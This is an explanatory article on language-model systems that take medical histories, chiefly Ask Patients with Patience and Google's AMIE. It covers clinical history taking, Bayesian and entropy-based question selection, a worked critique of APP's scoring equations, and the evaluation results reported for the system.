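# Guideline-driven medical questioning by language models: Ask Patients with Patience and Google's AMIE

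## How a medical history leads to a diagnosis

In medical questioning by language models, a large language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, interviews a patient and suggests what may be wrong. Two research systems show most of what researchers have tried. Ask Patients with Patience, which a group at Oxford and the Technical University of Munich presented in 2025, picks each question by a calculation over the text of a medical reference work. The first version of Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) learned to interview largely from simulated consultations, and researchers have since tested AMIE with actors and real patients. Both systems imitate the way doctors have long interviewed patients to reach a diagnosis, and their designs and scores are hard to understand without knowing how doctors do this.

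History taking means asking a patient about their symptoms, medical background and circumstances. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced AMIE, lists the conventional headings: the presenting complaint, past illnesses and medicines, family and social history, and a "systems review", which checks each organ system for symptoms the patient has not mentioned.

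The doctor usually starts with an open question. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on recorded consultations, describes British recordings from the 1970s in which doctors opened with "How can I help?" for a new problem and "How are you doing?" for a return visit. Such a question lets the patient choose where to begin, but it does not produce a full account. *Agenda setting and visit openings in primary care visits* covers 83 visits by patients taking opioids for chronic pain. When the doctor asked only a broad opening question, the patient offered one topic and they began discussing it immediately, without first establishing what else needed discussing. Studies cited in *Communication Tools for the Modern Doctor Bag* suggest that at least half of a patient's complaints never come up in a primary care interview.

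The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes how a clinician soon forms a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. For each condition, the clinician considers what a patient who had it would report, then asks follow-up questions to find out whether this patient reports it. Each answer moves some conditions up the list and others down. When one or two remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one explains all the findings, and asks more questions if it does not. The clinician can stop before reaching certainty, once the remaining doubt no longer prevents a sensible decision about treatment.

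Doctors must decide how soon to act as well as what is wrong. The National Academies cite aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) as diagnoses that cannot wait. Doctors test for these even when they only slightly suspect them, because missing one does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. In *Chronic Abdominal Pain and Recurring Abdominal Pain*, a page for the general public, Gotfried advises people with long-standing pain to see a doctor right away if they have a fever, vomit blood or wake at night from the pain. People with jaundice or loss of appetite, but none of those signs, should see a doctor within a few days. People with no warning signs can safely wait a little longer.

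The share of diagnoses that doctors reach from the history varies a good deal between studies. Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, collects three well-known figures: 82.5% among 80 patients in a 1975 British study by Hampton and colleagues, 56% among 630 patients in 1979, and 76% at an American outpatient unit in 1992. Benseñor does not mention that Hampton's doctors had also read the referral letter, which accounts for some of the 82.5%. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* reports this detail and adds a lower figure, 41% among 243 patients with chest symptoms. *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine* accepts the high figures for stable, awake patients who can communicate, but warns that they are hard to apply to emergency and intensive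 care. A system that can only talk faces the same limit on what a history can settle, and that limit differs between a general clinic and a ward of patients with chest pain.

### What the first message leaves out

In one-shot diagnosis, a model responds to a patient's first message, such as a complaint of months of stomach discomfort, with a list of possible causes. Multi-turn inquiry means asking follow-up questions over several exchanges before giving a diagnosis. *Ask Patients with Patience* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a patient who has lactose intolerance, an inability to digest the sugar in milk. The patient reports only general stomach discomfort because the link with dairy has never occurred to them. Asking broadly which food might have triggered the symptoms does not help, because the patient still has to make that connection. A specific question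 such as "Did you drink milk last night?" only requires the patient to remember what they drank.

The one-shot reply lacks information about the patient, which more medical knowledge would not supply. The model will quite likely include lactose intolerance in its list of possible diagnoses, but it has no grounds for ranking it higher or lower because the patient has not yet mentioned the milk.

Doctors treat the milk question as routine. Gotfried's *Chronic Abdominal Pain and Recurrent Abdominal Pain*, the professional version of the same topic, instructs doctors to ask specifically about milk and milk products, and suggests fizzy drinks, fruit juice and beans as other possible triggers. If the patient says yes to milk, the doctor needs to ask how much. Malik's *Carbohydrate Intolerance* reports that most people with the deficiency can tolerate 250 to 375 millilitres of milk, so cramps after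 a splash in coffee may point to something else. The symptoms also resemble those of irritable bowel syndrome, a common disorder of abdominal pain and altered bowel habits, so it is useful to ask whether the pain changes with a bowel movement.

The example slightly overstates what multi-turn inquiry can achieve. Malik notes that patients often recognise early in life that dairy upsets them, and that a careful history backed by a dietary trial can usually establish the diagnosis. But for chronic abdominal pain in general, Gotfried judges that history and physical examination alone seldom give a firm diagnosis, so even a perfect series of questions will often end in a request for tests.

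### Bayes' rule and entropy

A clinician who hears "yes, a large glass, and it was bad again" revises the list of possible diseases without calculating anything. Some dialogue systems do calculate the revision, using Bayes' rule. The probability of a disease after an answer equals its probability before the answer, multiplied by the chance that a patient with that disease would answer that way, and divided by the sum of the same product over all the diseases on the list.

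Take two diseases, A and B, at 50% each. The patient gives an answer that has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. Then:

P(A | answer) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

Disease A has risen from 50% to 90%, and B has dropped to 10%. Entropy puts a number on how much doubt remains. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is zero when one disease is certain. The formula multiplies each probability by its own logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

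H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A 50–50 split has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A 90–10 split has about 0.14 + 0.33, or 0.47 bits.

The same arithmetic can show how informative a question is before anyone asks it. The measure is expected information gain, the average fall in entropy, weighted by how likely each answer is. If the patient's only other possible answer has probability 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B, either answer lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If patients with A and patients with B would answer a question alike, its expected gain is zero.

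The starting probability strongly affects the result. If A starts at 1% instead of 50% and everything else stays the same, the same answer raises it only to about 8%. Pheochromocytoma is a rare tumour whose classic signs are headache, sweating and a rapid heartbeat. The National Academies warn that when a patient with high blood pressure has all three, doctors tend to overestimate the chance of this tumour because they forget how rare it is. The right starting probabilities also differ from clinic to clinic.

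Lower entropy is also not always better. If A is at 90% and the patient gives an answer that is nine times likelier under B, the list returns to 50–50 and the entropy rises to 1 bit, even though the doctor is now better informed. If the 0.9 supplied at the start was wrong, the entropy falls just as smoothly while the list converges on the wrong disease. Entropy also doesn't measure how dangerous each disease is. A list with muscle strain at 90% and pulmonary embolism at 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the same as a list with a cold at 90% and hay fever at 10%, but only the second patient can safely go home on those odds.

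People tried to use computers for this work long before language models. In 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted set out the logic and probability of diagnosis in *Science*. INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, scored hundreds of diseases in internal medicine against the findings a physician entered, and could ask for more. In the 1980s, DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, gave doctors a ranked list of diseases based on the findings they entered. In the 2010s, the British company Babylon put a probabilistic symptom checker on patients' phones. Babylon claimed in 2018 that its software matched doctors, but critics sharply questioned the evidence. The company collapsed in 2023. These programs worked mostly from a fixed vocabulary of findings, whereas a language model can take the patient's own words.

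### Guidelines and reference works

A dialogue system can take its diseases, questions and probabilities either from what the model learned in training or from text retrieved from a named medical source. Making the model base its output on retrieved text is called grounding, and the kind of text used matters a great deal.

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care from a professional or public body. Under the stricter definition in the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the authors must first review the evidence systematically and weigh what each alternative would do for patients against the harm it could cause. A trustworthy guideline also rates the strength of each recommendation. At NICE, the public body that issues guidance for the health service in England, independent committees of professionals, service users and lay members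 develop the guidelines. A typical example is the entry on irritable bowel syndrome in NICE's *Key priorities for implementation* (2008), which advises clinicians to consider the diagnosis only if bowel movements relieve the patient's abdominal pain or the pain comes with a change in bowel frequency or stool form. At least two of four further symptoms must also be present.

The MSD Manual is a different kind of text, a medical reference work that first appeared in 1899 as a small book for physicians and pharmacists. More than 350 experts, including Gotfried and Malik, now write its topics under an editorial board independent of the drug company that publishes it. It describes what causes diseases and symptoms, how they present, and how doctors investigate them. It also contains recommendations, such as Gotfried's advice to ask about milk, but that advice carries no evidence rating and no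 committee voted on it. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless call the manual a set of "guidelines" throughout.

Guidelines are probably not a bad source for deciding what to ask, although the National Academies observe that diagnosis is generally not their main focus and that their recommendations on diagnostic tests often rest on weaker evidence than those on treatment. A guideline on irritable bowel syndrome becomes useful once somebody suspects the condition, but a patient may arrive with only vague stomach discomfort. The Institute of Medicine also found thousands of guidelines of widely varying quality, and cites a study of American obstetric bulletins in which good and consistent scientific evidence supported only 29% of the recommendations.

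Either kind of text can enter a dialogue system in three places:

- The list of candidate diseases. The system retrieves a page on abdominal pain and takes its possible causes from there.
- The choice of questions. The same page advises asking about dairy, so the system asks about dairy.
- The plan of care, meaning tests, treatment and follow-up. This is what guidelines mostly cover.

A system can use a written source for some of these steps and rely on what the model learned in training for the others. Ask Patients with Patience uses the manual for the diseases and the questions, while a later version of AMIE uses guidelines mainly for the plan, so the term "guideline-driven" fits both only loosely.

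### Top-k accuracy and the OSCE

The usual score for a differential diagnosis is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. The score depends on the choice of k and on what counts as correct. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report that AMIE's list included the patient's final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and that the top three included it in 75%. Tu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if specialists judged it exact, very close or closely related to the true one.

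Top-k accuracy measures whether the list included the right diagnosis. It gives no credit for spotting a dangerous possibility in fourth place, and no penalty for padding the list with unlikely diseases. It also cannot separate good questions from good reasoning, because a strong diagnostician may reach the right answer despite a mediocre interview. Scoring also requires someone to decide which diagnosis is correct. In a written case, the author does this in advance. For their real patients, Brodeur and colleagues took the diagnosis from the medical chart eight weeks after the visit, so the standard was what other clinicians had concluded by then.

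Written cases come from the OSCE, the objective structured clinical examination, which Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee introduced in the 1970s to test medical students. Candidates see patient-actors, who are trained to play a patient from a written case, and examiners mark the candidates against set criteria. The examiner's pack states what a good candidate should do. In one British example that Tu and colleagues describe, the actor plays a patient who coughs up blood, and the pack lists a chest X-ray, CT scan, bronchoscopy and breathing tests as the appropriate investigations.

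The format's great strength is that a doctor and a machine can interview the same "patient", with the same facts available to whoever asks for them. Examiners can then compare how completely each took the history, how each treated the person, and the final list of possible diagnoses. However, the format cannot reproduce the mix of people in a waiting room. Only ten of the 159 cases in AMIE's first trial focused mainly on patients with no new worrying diagnosis, whereas Tu and colleagues point out that most diagnostic work in primary care consists of ruling disease out. By Bayes' rule, the same answer from a patient indicates a lower probability of disease where disease is rarer. A tendency to suspect disease does little harm when nearly every actor portrays someone who has one, but it could send many healthy people for tests in an ordinary clinic.

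Actors are also easier to interview than patients. An actor playing the lactose case has a prepared answer to a question about milk. A real patient may have milk with every meal and never have noticed a pattern, or may be too anxious to recall what they ate. Brodeur and colleagues list anxiety, varied ways of communicating and uneven health literacy among the things that standardised cases do not fully capture. An OSCE also cannot show whether patients recover, because the actors were never ill.

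## How Ask Patients with Patience chooses its next question

When a patient says they feel dizzy, a doctor or a language model could reasonably ask dozens of follow-up questions. Zhu and colleagues designed Ask Patients with Patience (APP) to choose by calculation. At each turn, APP drafts a few questions, estimates how the possible answers to each would change its list of diseases, and asks the one that should leave the least doubt. The aim is to reach the right diagnosis in as few exchanges as possible.

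A language model does all the reading, estimating and writing. The first version of the paper mostly used DeepSeek-v3 for this, with GPT-4o producing the English sentences. The calculation is a few lines of arithmetic on numbers the model supplies.

### From the first complaint to a page of the manual

The MSD Manual has a professional and a consumer edition, both with pages organised by symptom. APP matches its opening question and the patient's reply to one symptom in each edition. Zhu and colleagues write the pair as S_MSD = {S_prof, S_cons}. Patients rarely use the manual's vocabulary, so the model also reads the key points of a symptom's page before choosing a match. If a patient writes that the room spins when they roll over in bed, the model should choose "Dizziness and Vertigo" even though the patient used neither word.

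This step assumes that the first thing a patient mentions is the most important symptom. Zhu and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that clinicians also start from the most prominent complaint. It is often right, but some people having a heart attack complain mainly of an upset stomach, and a page on indigestion gives the system a starting list of mostly stomach disorders. In the equations, the dialogue has a turn number but S_MSD does not, so APP apparently keeps the same page for the whole conversation. Later answers can then reorder the diseases on the list, but nothing in the equations adds a missing one. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that drafts one question each turn specifically to look for diseases not yet on its list.

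### From the page to probabilities

A symptom page explains what causes the symptom, usually with a table of possible diseases and comments on each. It gives no percentages. It does use phrases such as "most common causes" and "less likely causes", and the model turns these, together with what the patient has said so far, into a probability for each disease. This is equation 1:

Pₜ(D | Γ(S_MSD), Sₜ) = { Pₜ(dᵢ | Γ(S_MSD), Sₜ) : dᵢ ∈ D, Σᵢ Pₜ(dᵢ | Γ(S_MSD), Sₜ) = 1 }  (1)

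- D is the list of possible diseases, and dᵢ is one disease on it. The index i runs from 1 to I, the length of the list.
- t is the number of exchanges so far.
- Sₜ is the dialogue up to that point, a series of questions and replies.
- Γ(S_MSD) is the text about causes that APP has retrieved from the manual.
- The upright bar means "given", and Σᵢ means "add up over all the diseases".

The model uses the manual's text and the conversation to assign each disease a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Zhu and colleagues shorten the expression for each probability to Pₜ(dᵢ).

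Equation 1 only labels numbers that a language model has written down, and those numbers don't come from counting patients. If the manual's page calls one disorder common and another rare, the model might write 40% and 2%, or 55% and 1%, and the manual gives no basis for choosing between the two pairs. Making the numbers add up to one also assumes that the patient's disease is on the list.

### Drafting questions and possible answers

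APP next drafts a pool of K questions, Qₜ₊₁ = {q₁, …, q_K}, where K is at most five. It bases them on sections of the manual such as "Diagnosis" and "What a doctor does", which describe what a clinician would want to know about this symptom.

For each question the model then writes two to five answers that this patient might plausibly give. In the notation, rₖˡ is answer number l to question number k, and L is the number of answers. For every answer and every disease, the model reads the manual's text on the disease, Γ(dᵢ), and estimates how likely a patient who had it would be to answer that way. Equation 2 multiplies this estimate by the disease's current probability:

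P(rₖˡ, dᵢ) = P(rₖˡ | Γ(dᵢ)) × Pₜ(dᵢ)  (2)

The left-hand side is the probability that the patient has disease dᵢ and gives answer rₖˡ. For example, a patient asked what their dizziness feels like might answer "the room is spinning." Suppose the model assigns this answer a probability of 0.4 under one disease and 0.1 under another, and both diseases currently have a probability of 50%. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so if the patient gave this answer, Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of the two diseases to 80% and 20%.

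The number of estimates grows quickly. With ten diseases, five possible questions and five possible answers to each question, Ask Patients with Patience needs 250 estimates before it asks the patient the next question.

Asking the model how likely an answer is under each disease appears to work better than supposing an answer and asking the model for new disease probabilities. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *BED-LLM*, using the game of 20 Questions. GPT-4o guessed the animal in 93% of games with the first approach and 70% with the second. Their explanation is that a model's uncertainty about a handful of possible answers is easier to measure, and more meaningful, than its uncertainty about a huge range of possible targets. A manual page lists far fewer diseases than there are animals, so the advantage may be smaller in medicine.

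The estimates can still be poor. *Dizziness and Vertigo* does not need to report how many patients with each disorder would say "spinning", and even a careful survey might not give a stable number. *Dizziness* (2017), a clinical review, finds that patients have difficulty describing the quality of the sensation but report its timing and triggers more consistently. A model's 0.4 for "it starts when I turn my head" could therefore be a reasonable estimate while its 0.4 for "spinning" is little more than a guess, but APP treats both numbers the same way.

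### Scoring the pool

Three more equations turn the estimates into a choice:

P(dᵢ | qₖ) = Σₗ P(rₖˡ, dᵢ) / Σⱼ Σₗ P(rₖˡ, dⱼ)  (3)

H_qₖ = −Σᵢ P(dᵢ | qₖ) × log P(dᵢ | qₖ)  (4)

q*ₜ₊₁ = arg min H_qₖ, over all qₖ in Qₜ₊₁  (5)

The numerator of equation 3 adds up one disease's products from equation 2 over all the listed answers to question qₖ. The denominator adds up these sums for every disease on the list, with j as the running index. Dividing gives each disease a new share, P(dᵢ | qₖ), and the shares again add up to one. Equation 4 computes the entropy of these shares. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, so the examples below use base 2 and bits. In equation 5, "arg min" means the item with the smallest value, and q*ₜ₊₁ is the question that APP will ask next.

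### Putting the question to the patient

The chosen question may still sound like a textbook, so APP rewrites it in everyday language, adds concrete cues, and often presents it as yes/no or multiple choice. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, "Have you eaten anything unusual?" becomes a question about foods like milk or drinks like soda, and "Do you feel dizzy?" becomes a choice between feeling a loss of balance and feeling that the surroundings are spinning even when everything is still.

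Rewording the dizziness question makes sense because people use "dizzy" for many different things. *Dizziness and Vertigo* (Formeister, 2025), the manual's page for the public, lists faintness, light-headedness, unsteadiness, a vague spaced-out feeling, a woozy or wobbly feeling, and vertigo (a sense of movement when nothing is moving). A "yes" to "Do you feel dizzy?" could mean any of these.

APP's reworded question covers only two items on this list. A patient who feels about to pass out has to say that neither option fits, or pick the nearer one. The professional page, MSD Manuals' *Dizziness and Vertigo*, recommends an open-ended question about the sensations because people mean different things by dizziness. So APP takes its questions from the manual but doesn't follow its advice on how to ask them. The question also presents the two sensations as alternatives, whereas epocrates' *Evaluation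 of dizziness* reports that over 60% of patients have more than one type of dizziness.

Closed questions are still useful when patients can easily answer them, as in the lactose case, where the patient only had to say whether they drank milk. Many people cannot say which kind of dizziness they have. A better closed question would probably ask whether the dizziness starts when the patient turns their head, since patients report triggers more reliably. The question about milk or soda also has a small flaw, because "yes" does not tell the doctor which of the two the patient drank, so APP may need another turn to find out.

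### What the score ought to measure

Zhu and colleagues call the quantity in equation 4 the expected entropy, and describe the winning question as the one that brings the greatest information gain. The standard measure is expected information gain, which Choudhury and colleagues trace to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Since every question in the pool starts from the same entropy, the one with the highest gain is the one that leaves the lowest entropy on average:

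Expected entropy of qₖ = Σₗ P(rₖˡ) × H(D | rₖˡ)

Here P(rₖˡ) is the overall probability that the patient gives answer rₖˡ, and H(D | rₖˡ) is the entropy of the disease list after that answer. P(rₖˡ) is the sum of the products in equation 2 over all the diseases.

The expected gain weights each answer by its probability, so a question that could settle the diagnosis may still score low. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and 10% of patients with the first disease, but none with the second, would say yes when asked if they cough up blood. A yes would settle the diagnosis. But only 5% of all these patients would say yes, and a no would barely change the probabilities, so the expected gain is only about 0.05 bits.

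The same gain can be written as the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would have if the target were already known. This form shows more clearly what makes a question good. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the player must identify a famous man born in the 20th century. In their made-up figures, asking whether he is European gains 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, while asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. The player can't predict either answer, but knowing who the man is would remove most of the uncertainty about whether he is European and almost none about his taste in metal. Likewise, the best medical questions are ones whose answers the doctor can't predict now but could if they knew the disease.

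People seem to agree with this measure fairly well. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), human judges compared pairs of questions from a guessing game. They preferred the question with the higher expected gain in 76.5% of 200 pairs, and in 86.5% of the pairs where they were highly confident.

### What the printed equations measure

To calculate the expected entropy, one works out the disease list after each possible answer, takes the entropy of each list, and averages the results. Equations 3 and 4 instead combine the answers into a single list before taking its entropy, and combining them removes the differences that the score is meant to measure.

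Suppose the listed answers to a question cover everything a patient could say, without overlapping. For each disease, their probabilities then sum to one:

Σₗ P(rₖˡ | Γ(dᵢ)) = 1, for every dᵢ

The top line of equation 3 becomes Pₜ(dᵢ) × 1. The bottom line becomes the sum of all the current disease probabilities, which is 1. So:

P(dᵢ | qₖ) = Pₜ(dᵢ)

The new list is the same as the old one, so every question in the pool gets the same score, the entropy that APP started with, and equation 5 produces a five-way tie. This also fits common sense, since asking someone whether the room is spinning reveals nothing about their illness until they reply. Choudhury and colleagues require that, in any valid method of this kind, the current beliefs not depend on which question comes next.

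A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose diseases A and B each have a probability of 50%, and APP has three questions to choose from. The first distinguishes the diseases very well, because patients with A say yes with probability 0.9 and patients with B with probability 0.1. The second is useless because 70% of patients say yes under either disease. The third has three possible answers, but the model has listed only two of them. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the probability of an answer under A and then under B.

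| Question | Listed answers (A / B) | Sum under A / B | Score from equations 3 and 4 | Correct expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Yes 0.9 / 0.1; no 0.1 / 0.9 | 1 / 1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Useless | Yes 0.7 / 0.7; no 0.3 / 0.3 | 1 / 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Good, with an answer missing | 0.6 / 0.1 and 0.3 / 0.1; missing: 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.68 bits | 0.60 bits |

For the excellent question, equation 3 gives A a share of 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5, and B gets the same, so the score is 1 bit. The useless question gets the same shares and the same score, although the correct calculation gives the two questions different scores.

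The printed rule selects the question with the missing answer. Its listed answers sum to 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B, so equation 3 gives A a share of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The entropy of an 82–18 split is 0.68 bits. The question is a decent one, but the rule selects it because its list of answers is incomplete. If the model had also listed the third answer, the score would have worsened to 1 bit, tying with the useless question.

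Ordinary noise in the model's estimates can have the same effect. The model estimates each probability separately, and nothing in equations 2 to 5 makes the estimates for a disease sum to one. If the estimates for a poor question add up to 0.95 under disease A and 0.70 under disease B, that question scores 0.98 bits and ranks ahead of an excellent one that scores exactly 1. Overlapping answers can push the sums above one. A patient can feel both unsteady and as if the room were spinning, so the probabilities of those two answers could add up to 1.4 under a disease that often causes both.

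The errors may be systematic. Suppose disease A has a probability of 70% and disease B 30%, and APP is scoring a yes/no question to which 90% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B would say yes. The correct expected entropy is 0.53 bits. If the model lists both answers, the printed formula gives 0.88, the same as the entropy at the start. If it lists only versions of "yes", such as "yes, badly" and "yes, a little", the score drops to 0.43. If it lists only versions of "no", the score is 0.77. The rule therefore gives better scores to questions whose listed answers fit the leading disease. The model writes those answers from the dialogue so far, so it could easily favour answers of that kind.

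APP's preference for closed questions makes the problem of ties in equation 3 worse, because the possible answers to a yes/no question are easy to list in full (yes, no, and perhaps "I'm not sure"). The simpler the question is for the patient, the more likely the list is to be complete, and the closer the scores come to a tie. Open questions can still get different scores because nobody could list all their answers.

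### How to repair it, and whether the software needs repair

Equation 2 supplies every number needed for the correct score, so the language model has no further work to do. The calculation applies Bayes' rule to each answer separately, takes the entropy of each resulting list of disease probabilities, multiplies it by the probability of that answer, and adds up the results. An extra entry, "anything else", covers missing answers and takes the remaining probability under each disease. In the table's third question, this entry would get 0.1 under A and 0.8 under B, and the score would be 0.60 bits.

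In MedClarify, Wong and colleagues correctly compute the entropy after a supporting answer and after a refuting one before averaging them, though they always weight the two equally. Their rule separates the excellent question from the useless one, but it would badly overrate the question about coughing up blood, giving it a gain of 0.50 bits instead of 0.05.

This analysis is derived from the printed equations, and the software may compute something else. Zhu and colleagues describe the score as expected entropy, so if the code used the standard formula, the system would have worked and the mistake would be only in the paper's equations. Confirming which score APP used would require the code that produced the results. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues announced that the code would appear in a repository named SuperMedIntel/AskPatients, but the abstract they published in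 November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, omits that announcement.

Making the software follow equation 3 might matter less than expected. All five questions in the pool come from the manual's advice on what to find out, so a random pick would often be sensible too. APP can therefore do better than an ordinary chatbot even if its scoring rule contributes nothing. A fair test of the rule would compare APP with a copy that picks at random from the same five questions.

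### Looking only one question ahead

Zhu and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that APP judges each question by how much doubt it removes immediately, without considering what it could ask afterwards. They warn that the system may therefore settle into a "local minimum", where each step looks like the best available but the whole sequence is longer or less informative than it could have been. This could happen even if each step were scored perfectly.

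The lactose example shows how this can happen. Suppose two explanations for a patient's cramps are equally likely. Under the first, the patient is lactose intolerant and gets cramps on exactly the days they drink milk, which is half of all days. Under the second, the cramps are unrelated to milk and also occur on half of all days. APP can ask "Did you drink milk yesterday?" or "Did you have cramps yesterday?" Either question alone gives no information about which explanation is right, because the chance of a yes is 50% under both. Together, the two answers give about 0.31 bits on average. If one is yes and the other no, lactose intolerance is ruled out.

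The pool might also contain some weak questions, each with a 60% chance of a yes under one explanation and 40% under the other. Each gives about 0.03 bits of information. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose one of these over the question about milk, which gives no information by itself. After two turns it has gained about 0.06 bits, while asking about both milk and cramps would have given it five times as much.

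A doctor would avoid the problem by asking whether the cramps come on the days the patient drinks milk, which gets both facts at once. APP could do this too if that question were in the pool. Planning further ahead is a more general solution but takes more computation. With five questions and five answers to each, looking two steps ahead means scoring 125 possible follow-up questions at every turn, each with its own set of estimated answers.

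Zhu and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, or planning over several steps. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) have since tried reinforcement learning in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. They trained a small model over whole conversations with expected information gain as the reward, so most of the computation happens during training and the model can then ask good questions without a search. Its success rate at 20 Questions more than doubled. It also gathered information better on MediQ, a set of medical cases it had not seen in training, which suggests that the skill carries over from the game to diagnosis to some extent.

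### After the patient answers

In the step-by-step account, once the patient has replied, APP adds the new question and reply to the dialogue. The model then rereads the whole conversation and the manual's text and writes a new set of probabilities. APP uses the estimates from equation 2 only to choose the question. The overview in the first version of the paper describes a more complex update, which applies Bayes' rule to those estimates. APP could do this when the reply resembles one of the listed answers, because it has already estimated how likely each of those answers is under each disease.

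A model that rereads the conversation can use details that no listed answer would include. For example, a patient may answer the question about spinning by mentioning that they started taking a new blood pressure pill last week.

The disadvantage is that the new probabilities need not follow from the old ones. Wong and colleagues warn that when a model generates new scores from scratch at every turn, it tends to focus too much on the same few striking details and may disregard its earlier inferences. The ranking can then change between turns for no medical reason. MedClarify instead updates the previous probabilities explicitly with Bayes' rule.

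Evidence from 20 Questions suggests that this can be a serious problem. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o became too confident too soon and regularly proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers. They also found that both faults got worse as the conversation grew longer. Their method checks each candidate against all previous answers and throws out those that don't fit. Without this check, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 93% to 25% on animals and from 86% to 52% on celebrities.

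Medicine is more forgiving than the game in one respect, because a single atypical symptom rarely rules out a disease. APP also works from the manual's list of causes, whereas the model in the game had to come up with its own candidates. The drop would probably be smaller for APP, but good questions alone would not prevent it. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, models whose questions were about equally informative still differed substantially in final accuracy, because some made better use of the answers.

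When APP gives a disease a probability of 80%, that number is the model's judgement after reading a manual page and a conversation. It could be read as a frequency only if someone collected many patients to whom APP had given 80% and found that about eight in ten had the disease.

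## What the tests of Ask Patients with Patience found

Zhu and colleagues tested APP on 100 simulated patients, played by a language model using profiles based on old online chats. APP questioned each patient for six rounds, and three experts then compared its diagnosis with the one a doctor had typed in the original chat. APP was run with two language models and scored higher than the same models working alone. But with the better model, APP had most of its lead before it asked any follow-up questions.

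### A hundred chats from a Chinese website

The chats come from *ReMeDi* (Yan, Pei and colleagues, 2021), a public dataset of nearly 97,000 conversations between doctors and patients on the consultation site ChunYuYiSheng. Annotators with a medical background labelled 1,557 of them in detail. The labelled set excludes very short conversations and any with images or audio. Only 2% of the labelled utterances contain a diagnosis, which Yan and colleagues attribute to doctors being very cautious about diagnosing online. Zhu and colleagues found 329 dialogues that contained a diagnosis and used 100 of them, covering 72 diseases in 18 specialties.

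This selection probably makes the cases easier than average, because it excludes every chat in which the doctor declined to name a disease. It also makes the "correct" answer the opinion of a doctor who never examined the patient, so APP lost marks if it was right and that doctor was wrong.

APP asks questions that the original doctor did not, so replaying the old chat would not answer them. DeepSeek-v3 therefore summarised each chat into a profile of the patient's personality, symptoms, background and intentions, and answered APP's questions in character. The labelled chats average only about 300 Chinese characters, including the doctor's lines. If APP asks about something the chat never mentions, such as milk, DeepSeek-v3 has to dodge the question or make up an answer. In the first version of the paper, the prompt encouraged DeepSeek-v3 to add details of daily life that suited the character.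 The chats also included the doctor's diagnosis, so the profiles could have contained hints of it.

### The diagnosis scores

The experts gave 5 for an exact match, 4 for a very close diagnosis, 3 for a closely related one that might still help, 2 for a related one that probably would not help, and 0 for an unrelated one. The scale has no score of 1. In one example from the first version, the online doctor had diagnosed diffuse otitis externa (inflammation of the ear canal) and APP answered "otitis externa", which would probably earn a 4.

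| System | One-shot | Multi-turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP with DeepSeek-v3 | 3.35 | 3.59 | +0.24 |
| DeepSeek-v3 alone | 3.08 | 3.17 | +0.09 |
| APP with Qwen-72B | 3.06 | 3.14 | +0.08 |
| Qwen-72B alone | 2.89 | 3.07 | +0.18 |

APP's best average falls between "closely related" and "very close". Its final lead over DeepSeek-v3 alone is 0.42, or 42 points over 100 cases. APP could have gained this lead by scoring one point higher in 42 cases, or by getting eight or nine cases exactly right that DeepSeek-v3 got completely wrong. The average doesn't show which happened, though the two would mean quite different things for patients.

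The choice of language model mattered about as much as APP did. APP with Qwen-72B, after all its questions, scored slightly below DeepSeek-v3 alone.

### Retrieval or questioning

With DeepSeek-v3, APP already led the plain model by 0.27 in the one-shot comparison, nearly two thirds of its final lead. At that point APP had no more information about the patient than the plain model, but it did have a page of the MSD Manual listing possible causes and a prompt that made it weigh them. The questions added the other 0.15, but this gain may not come from choosing them well, because APP also rereads the manual's text each time it revises its probabilities.

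With Qwen-72B, APP's lead over the plain model shrank from 0.17 to 0.07 over the conversation. Plain Qwen-72B gained more than twice as much from its own questions as APP gained from questions scored by entropy. If APP's scoring rule picked better questions, the lead should have grown.

By contrast, in the first version of the paper, from February 2025, APP's lead over a plain multi-turn model grew with more questions. Across 70 dialogues covering 58 diseases, the lead rose from 0.5 percentage points at the start to 1.9 after six rounds (85.7% against 83.8%). Nearly all of APP's improvement came from the first follow-up question, which raised its score from 84.2% to 85.5%, while the next four together added 0.2 percentage points.

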